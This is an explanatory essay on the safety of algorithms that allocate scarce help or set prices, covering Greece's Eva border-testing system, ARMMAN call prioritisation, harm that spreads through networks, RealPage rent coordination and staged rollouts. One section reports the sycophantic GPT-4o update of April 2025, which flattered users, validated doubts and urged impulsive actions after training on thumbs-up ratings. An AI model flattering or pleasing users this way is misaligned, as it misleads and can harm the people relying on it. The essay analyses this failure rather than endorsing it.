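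Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, so small samples could be very misleading. If 2 percent of one type of traveller were infected, ten times the average, 50 tests of that type would still have a 36 percent chance of finding no infections. A greedy system would then send its tests elsewhere and might never detect the infections. Hamsa Bastani, one of Eva's designers, had co-written the earlier paper recommending greedy learners where people are varied enough. But here the team warned that a greedy rule would leave a "blind spot" when infections suddenly rose.

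Results took up to two days. A type with few results would look just as uncertain the next morning, so a simple rule would keep assigning it tests even with dozens still at the laboratory. Eva therefore accounted for the expected information from pending tests.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that during August and September Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. In October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, the figure fell to 1.36. Choosing whom to test has no benefit if a country can test everyone. At the peak, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or positive test rates would have. Reported cases typically lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers.

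No airport ran random testing for comparison, so the team estimated what it would have found by reweighting Eva's own results by how likely Eva had been to test each type of traveller. At a hypothetical airport that can test 20 percent of arrivals, Eva tests 80 percent of travellers from high-risk regions and finds 40 infections, and tests 5 percent of everyone else and finds 2. Random testing would test a quarter as many high-risk travellers and find about 10 infections, and would test four times as many of the others and find about 8. Eva therefore finds 42 infections, compared with an estimated 18 for random testing, a ratio of 2.3. If Eva had found 1 infection among the others instead of 2, the ratio would be 2.9.

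The method works well if the testing probabilities are right, but it depends heavily on the few positives found in rarely tested types. If Eva had never tested some type, the reweighted data would contain no infections from it, and the estimate would exaggerate Eva's advantage. The exploratory tests therefore also made the evaluation possible. The measured gain is in infections found at the border, not infections prevented in Greece.

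### Who never gets a call

In the table of three mothers, A is the most likely to stop listening and has the lowest index. If someone like C is always on the list, A never gets a call. This may be the best use of scarce help if the estimate for A is correct. If it is wrong, the programme won't find out, because it has to call mothers like A to learn how they respond.

Verma, Verma and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of the mothers in their trials never received a call. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, call the general problem *lock-in*. A model that estimates each action separately keeps its old estimate for any untried action, however often the operator retrains it. They prove that if the true effect of the untried action keeps improving, the total loss can grow with the square of time. For example,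 the advantage of calling a neglected group over current practice might grow by 0.01 weeks of listening per call each week. At one call a week, the total loss would be about 0.55 weeks of listening after ten weeks and about 50 after a hundred.

A programme can avoid lock-in by assuming that people it knows little about will respond well. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022) does this by computing each index from the most favourable response that the data still allow, much as UCB does for ordinary bandits. Its tests on ARMMAN data were simulations. Parikh and colleagues compare such open-ended exploration with a short experiment on a random sample, designed to limit the expected loss. They find the experiment preferable when a bad trial causes large losses and the old estimates may still be right. ARMMAN could, for instance, spend a month reserving 50 calls a week for randomly chosen low-ranked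 mothers.

The same problem arises with places. *Bayesian adaptive algorithms for locating HIV mobile testing services* simulates a mobile service that must choose which zone to visit. Thompson sampling, which learned about each zone separately, found an average of 78 new cases. A method that also used results from neighbouring zones found 93 and won 80 percent of the runs. Using neighbours' results provides an estimate for zones nobody has visited, but it can also make a zone with a small outbreak look safe when the zones around it are healthy.

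More recent work on HIV involves choosing among people instead of places. *AI and network intervention for HIV prevention* (Tambe, 2026) describes a method for picking the next person to test from the contacts of people already tested. Each test can reveal new contacts, so the method ranks people partly by whom their tests might lead to. The results so far come from simulations, and a trial is planned in South Africa. However well the algorithm ranks known contacts, it could miss someone with no known link to a tested person unless the programme also starts from new places.

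Being chosen isn't always a benefit. Travellers Eva chose for testing had to isolate for a day or two while they waited for results, so part of the burden of exploration fell on people from regions with little data.

### What fairer rules cost

An operator can change who gets help by guaranteeing each group a minimum number of calls, giving some people's outcomes extra weight, drawing lots, or trying to equalise what each group gains. The example of the three mothers illustrates how these rules can reduce total listening. Suppose a programme has 100 calls a week and plenty of listening mothers of each kind. In this model, the number of weeks of listening added by each call to a listening mother equals her index.

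| Rule | Calls to A, B and C | Weeks of listening gained |
|---|---|---|
| Highest index | 0, 0, 100 | 60 |
| At least 10 calls per group | 10, 10, 80 | 52 |
| Equal numbers of calls | 33, 33, 33 | 32 |
| Equal gains | 53, 34, 13 | 23 |

The minimum reduces the benefit by 14 percent. Requiring equal gains reduces it by 62 percent, because more than half of the calls then go to the mothers they help least. The loss depends on how far apart the indices are. If all three were close to 0.6, any of these rules would reduce the benefit very little.

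In the first ARMMAN trial, calling mothers in order of enrolment saved 101 weeks of listening, while choosing them by the index saved 622. Treating everyone alike by taking turns therefore gave up roughly five-sixths of the benefit. The difference between the two methods was uncertain, though, and the smaller gains in the follow-up trials suggest that taking turns may often give up less.

Practitioners seem to ask for extra weight. Tambe's examples are slightly favouring mothers who work late shifts, favouring those who struggle with technology, and favouring outlying districts when Ethiopia decides where to put health posts. In the table, however, A's outcomes would have to count more than four times as much as C's before A got a single call. A slight preference changes the order only among people whose indices are already close, so an operator who wants to be certain of reaching a group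 should set a minimum instead.

Setting a minimum also lets the programme test the estimate that kept the group off the list. If calls really cut A's chance of stopping from 60 percent to 10 percent, rather than to 50, her index would be 0.71 and she should come before C. After ten calls, one mother would then typically stop instead of five, and the programme could notice within a week or two. Some of the 14 percent therefore goes toward testing the estimate, and the programme could lower the minimum later if the estimate held up.

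None of these rules helps people who are never put on the list. In the study of health outcomes, a woman was eligible for a call only if she had answered at least one automated message in the previous four weeks, partly to check that her number still worked. Removing inactive women cut the pool from 34,453 to 19,970. Some of those removed had probably changed their numbers or no longer wanted the messages, but others may have shared a phone or lost their signal, and a telephone programme can't easily tell these groups apart.

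## What happens to safety when people are not independent

The cellular model calculates the risk to a population from the separate risks to its members. For the six-person pilot, this gave a 47 percent chance of any harm. The calculation still holds when people share a budget, but it can fail if harm spreads from one person to another, if harm appears only when many people get the same treatment, or if one mistake in the policy affects everyone at once.

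### Harm that spreads

Suppose each person who comes to harm goes on to harm R others on average, as when someone misled by a feed passes a false rumour to friends. One case leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. The expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R), for R below 1.

That is 2 cases at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. At R = 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, so only the size of the population bounds the harm.

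The total varies widely around its average. If the number of people each case harms follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, then at R = 0.9 about 41 percent of first cases harm nobody else. The standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the mean, because a few long chains account for most of the harm. An operator can therefore learn little about R from one isolated case in a pilot.

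An estimate of 0.9 would have a margin of error of about 0.19 either way, even with 100 traced cases. The true value could be 0.71, which gives a multiplier of 3.5 for each case, or 1.09, which gives no finite multiplier. A pilot designed to harm few people will produce far fewer than 100 cases.

When harm can spread from person to person, it affects some safety rules more than others. The chance that anyone comes to harm stays at 47 percent, because harm can't spread until someone has been harmed. The looser rule, which allowed a pilot of 16 people, caps the chance of two or more harms at 50 percent. That chance is 49 percent if people are independent. If R is 0.5, it rises to 61 percent, counting people outside the pilot, which is over the limit.

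Rules that protect a vulnerable class can fail too. The shield in Åslund and Lomuscio's algorithm can keep every child on the old, safe policy, but a child can still pick up the harm from an adult on the new one. A short time window also misses later cases. Their simulated recommender looked two steps ahead. If each case causes 0.9 new ones on average (R = 0.9) and each link in the chain takes one step, the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 cases after two steps and 10 eventually.

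### When influence fades with distance

An operator may not need to model the whole population if people far apart in the network barely affect each other. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies a model in which a person's next state depends on their own state and action and on the states of their direct neighbours. In its epidemic example, a healthy person with m infected neighbours stays healthy with probability (1 − β)ᵐ, where β depends on the protective measure chosen for that person. With β = 0.1 and three infected neighbours, the probability is about 0.73.

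Their condition is called *exponential decay*. Let Qᵢ be the total future reward that the learner expects from person i. Compare two situations that are identical for everyone within κ links of i but may differ in any way further out. The condition requires that

| Qᵢ − Qᵢ′ | ≤ c ρ^(κ+1), with ρ below 1.

If it holds, the learner can ignore everyone more than κ links away and make only a small error.

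Qu and colleagues prove that the condition always holds if the learner discounts the future, multiplying the value of a reward t steps away by γᵗ. Influence moves one link per step, so a distant event reaches person i only after the discount has reduced its importance. But the guarantee can be weak. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the error below 1 percent of the largest possible total requires a radius of 43 links. Most members of a large social network are within five or six links of each other, so a radius of 43 includes everyone.

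Discounting also only changes how much the learner counts later harm. It doesn't stop the harm from happening. For safety, a more relevant result is in Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, which drops the discount and looks at the long-run average. Exponential decay then fails in general. It does hold if, for every person i,

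Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ρ < 1,

where Cᵢⱼ is the most that a change in person j's current state can shift the probabilities of i's next state. The sum includes the effect of i's own state and action.

In the earlier example of ARMMAN's health messages, which uses invented numbers, a mother who is listening continues with probability 0.9, and one who has stopped returns with probability 0.1 if nobody calls her. Her current state therefore shifts her probability of listening next by 0.8, so the combined influence of her friends must be less than 0.2 for the condition to hold. If each friend's listening can shift that probability by 0.04, the condition holds with four friends (a total of 0.96) but fails with six (1.04).

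In a network where everyone has the same number of friends, this condition is equivalent to requiring that R be below 1. If a mother stops listening for a week, she loses a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 weeks of her own listening. During each of those weeks she shifts four friends by 0.04 each, so R is 5 × 4 × 0.04 = 0.8. With six friends, R is 1.2. The condition uses worst-case influences, so a network that fails it may still be safe.

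Later work such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still builds on exponential decay, but the property alone doesn't make learning safe or keep the amount of computation small. A person and four friends, with two states and two actions each, have 1,024 joint combinations. If each friend has three other friends, the group within two links has 17 people and about 17 billion combinations. The 2019 algorithm's guarantee also assumes that every combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood keeps coming up during learning. If some of those combinations are harmful, a safety rule has to forbid them, which violates the proof's assumption.

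### Rents and shared software

Some harms don't show up in any one person's state. Adding one car to a road doesn't noticeably delay anyone, but adding ten thousand can stop traffic. A regulator who checks people one at a time may never detect such harms.

Rent-setting software is a well-documented case. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend to landlords a rent for each flat. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates how renters in ten American cities respond to prices. According to slides on the study by Calder-Wang and Kim, a typical building that raises its rent by 1 percent on its own loses about 3.3 percent of its demand. If all buildings raise their rents by 1 percent together, they lose only about 1.3 percent, because renters have fewer cheaper flats to move to.

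A rough calculation shows how a pilot in one building can mislead. The average rent is $1,431 a month, so a 1 percent rise adds about $14. Suppose a landlord makes $439 a month on each let flat, the margin at which raising the rent in one building brings no gain. That building loses 3.3 percent of its lettings, which costs about $14 per flat and cancels the extra rent. If every building raises its rent, lost lettings cost only about $6 per flat, and landlords gain roughly $8 or $9. A trial in one building would therefore show no gain for the landlord and a harm that tenants could escape by moving, but neither result would hold at full rollout.

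Comparing users of the software with other landlords in the same city doesn't solve the problem. In the slides' simple model, users coordinate their rents and other landlords then charge the same higher price, so the difference in rent between the two groups is zero.

Calder-Wang and Kim therefore also compare neighbourhoods where different shares of buildings use the software, using data on 37,216 buildings from 2005 to 2019. During the 2008–2010 recession, users of pricing software charged less than other landlords and filled more flats, which suggests that the software helped them respond to the market. But where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Faster responses alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction. Unobserved differences in costs could also produce the pattern, so they tested two models of landlords'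 behaviour. The model in which users of the same program maximise their joint profit fit the data better. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different programs.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The February 2026 paper estimates it at $25 a month per flat across 4.2 million flats, while the slides from six days later give $53. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, and estimated it at $70 a month, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

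### What happened to RealPage

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave the company private data about their leases and that its software used the data to recommend rents to all of them. According to the complaint, RealPage had about 80 percent of the market for such software, and an executive told a landlord that competitors' data could reveal a chance for "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase".

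In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a settlement with RealPage. The company must stop using competitors' private data when it calculates a rent, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. The models can't estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the company paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's separate case was still going on at the time.

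Renters had brought their own class action against RealPage and dozens of landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved the settlements in an October filing. The nearly $360 million comes to about $86 for each of 4.2 million flats before legal fees, which equals three to four months of the overcharge at its lowest estimate. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group).

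The federal settlement restricts the data that connect competing landlords, but one company can still recommend rents to many of them. How much the settlement will lower rents depends on why they rose. Better information can change prices even if every landlord acts alone. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to distinguish this effect from collusion.

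### Limits on the whole population

If the harm is defined for the population as a whole, the safety rule can be too. *Mean-field* methods track the share of people in each state, written μ, instead of each person's state. They assume infinitely many identical people, so one person's random behaviour has no effect on μ. A person's next state may depend on μ, so these methods can model crowding without specifying who affects whom.

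*Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2024) requires a safety score h(μ) to stay at or above a threshold at every step. In its main example, a ride-hailing fleet must not abandon quiet districts, and the score is entropy, which is highest when the cars are spread evenly. In a simplified city with four districts, a fleet split 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent has 68 percent of the maximum entropy, and one split 50, 20, 15 and 15 percent has 89 percent. A threshold of 85 percent would allow only the second.

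At first, the learner can't accurately predict how its instructions will move the fleet, so it adds a safety margin. If its forecast of μ could be wrong by up to d, and that error could change the score by at most L × d, the predicted score must exceed the threshold by at least L × d. The margin shrinks as data accumulate. In a simulation based on vehicle records from Shenzhen, the learned policy kept the fleet above an 85 percent threshold throughout the evening peak. A policy without the constraint served demand well but fell below the threshold.

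Jusup and colleagues say that they protect the system as a whole, not each member. μ gives the share of people in each state but doesn't record who they are. A rule that at most 5 percent of people may be in an unsafe state at any time is therefore met if everyone spends about two and a half weeks a year in it, or if the same 5 percent stay there all year.

Real populations are finite, so the actual share of people in a state varies around its average. *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents* (Fu and Dubey, 2026) shows how this variation matters when there is a limit on that share. A planner that considers only the average will often push the average up to the limit, because the reward is highest there. The actual share then exceeds the limit about half the time. A larger population makes the excess smaller but no less frequent.

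In the simulation, at most half of the electric cars may charge fast at once, and the chance of breaking this limit at any step must be no more than 30 percent. The table compares a planner that considers only the average with one that leaves a margin.

| Cars | Breaches, average only | Breaches, with margin | Reward given up for the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 6% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 52% | 8% | 5.8% |
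| 200 | 51% | 7% | 4.1% |

The breach rates are for the worst single step, so the chance of a breach during the 12 steps can be higher. The margin is a multiple of the standard deviation, which shrinks as the population grows. Suppose at most 5 percent of people may be unsafe, and the operator accepts a 10 percent chance of exceeding that limit. Under Fu and Dubey's formula, the operator must aim for an average of about 2.6 percent with 400 independent people, and about 4.7 percent with 40,000.

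The smaller margin for large populations depends on people's random variations cancelling out. They don't cancel if everyone has the same bad luck at the same time, and Fu and Dubey leave such common shocks to future work.

### One mistake that reaches everybody

Suppose a policy serves 10,000 people, each with a 1 percent risk of harm. On average 100 people come to harm, however their risks are related. The standard deviation is

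√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)c] ),

where n is the number of people, p is each person's risk and c is the correlation between any two people's outcomes. If the harms are independent, c is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10. If everyone comes to harm together or not at all, c is 1 and it is about 995. A correlation of just 0.01 already raises it from 10 to 100, and a safety test on individuals would hardly notice a correlation that small.

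A shared error makes it easier to meet a rule against any harm, because most of the time nobody is harmed. But it raises the chance of at least 200 harms from almost zero to 1 percent. A regulator who worries about shared errors therefore needs a separate cap on very large numbers of harms.

The cellular model is open to a shared error of this kind because its learner pools everybody's data. The safety theorem does not cover a set of cases with total probability up to δ, and in those cases the estimate can be wrong for everyone at once.

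### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

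OpenAI first tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations also looked good, though none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the user tests were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger user test would probably have given the same result with a narrower margin of error. The tests measured ratings, preferences and usage, and people often rate agreeable answers highly. Training had already rewarded some of the same reactions that counted as success in the tests.

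The rollout began on a Thursday and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. By then, the same faulty policy had been answering people for several days. The account gives no estimate of how many people were harmed, so it is better evidence of how a shared error can go undetected in a pilot than of how much damage this one did.

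### Monoculture

Different organisations can also share an error if they buy the same system or train on the same data. Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*. Suppose 10,000 good applicants apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 percent of them. If the employers' errors are independent, about 10 people are rejected by all three. If the employers use the same screening tool, all three reject the same 1,000 people. Each employer makes 1,000 wrong decisions in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference.

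In 2022 Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues used standard datasets to test whether sharing components makes such repeated failures more common. Sharing training data reliably made them more common, but sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that monoculture can do damage even if the shared system is more accurate than what it replaces. Suppose two employers each hire one of three applicants, two good and one bad. Each employer's own ranking puts the bad applicant first 20 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 50 percent. The first employer therefore hires the bad applicant 20 percent of the time. Otherwise, the second employer chooses independently between the bad applicant and the remaining good one, and chooses the bad one 35 percent of the time. The chance that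 someone hires the bad applicant is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 48 percent.

Now both employers use a slightly better algorithm, which ranks the bad applicant first 19 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 51 percent. They hire the top two names on the same list, so the chance that one of them hires the bad applicant is 19 + 30 = 49 percent. Either employer would do better with the algorithm if hiring alone, but together they do slightly worse because the second employer no longer adds a separate opinion.

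### What containment costs

An operator can limit shared errors by launching in stages or by running several policies. In the table, the population is 10,000 and each policy is assumed to have a 1 percent chance of a flaw that harms everyone it serves.

| Arrangement | Average harm | Chance of any harm | Chance of over 1,000 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone at once | 100 | 1% | 1% |
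| 100 people first, flaw always noticed | 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 100 people first, flaw noticed 80% of the time | 21 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Ten independent policies, 1,000 people each | 100 | 9.6% | 0.4% |

Staging works very well if the first stage measures the harm and lasts long enough for it to appear. In the GPT-4o case, the first stage did not measure the harm, so it gave little protection. Staging also delays the benefits of a good policy. If the policy is worth one unit a week to each person, the other 9,900 people lose a total of 19,800 units during a two-week first stage. That loss may matter little for a new feed but a lot for a vaccine during an epidemic.

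Releasing an agent in stages gives less protection against harm that spreads, because people in the first stage can pass it to people outside. If each affected person passes the harm to an average of one or more others, keeping the first stage small doesn't limit how far it can go. Staging also gives little warning of harm like higher rents if each stage is scattered thinly across many cities, since no city then has enough users for the effect to appear.

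Separate regions suit both of these problems better. An operator can launch to everyone in one city and watch the whole rental market, or confine an outbreak to one island. But the separation has to be nearly complete. In a standard epidemic model, an outbreak with R = 1.5 that takes hold in a region of 1,000 people reaches about 580 of them. If 1 percent of their onward contacts are in other regions, they cause about nine new cases there, almost certainly enough to start another outbreak. Regions also give less precise results than the same number of scattered people, as the cluster experiments on Airbnb showed, and people in the first region bear the risk for everyone else. Separate regions don't help against a shared error unless the operator launches in them at different times or gives them different policies.

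Running ten policies instead of one leaves the average harm unchanged, but makes at least one failure more likely and a very large one less likely. It also splits the data. If regret grows with the square root of the number of people served, ten separate learners together have about 3.2 times the regret of one learner serving everyone. Less data could also make each policy more likely to be flawed, and if that chance rose from 1 to 2 percent, average harm would double to 200. Policies trained on the same data may still share flaws.

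Calder-Wang and Kim found that coordination on rents did not extend from one program to another, which suggests that competing software would help. But separate learners can end up charging high prices without sharing a program. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in markets with two competitors, but not where a station had no competitor.
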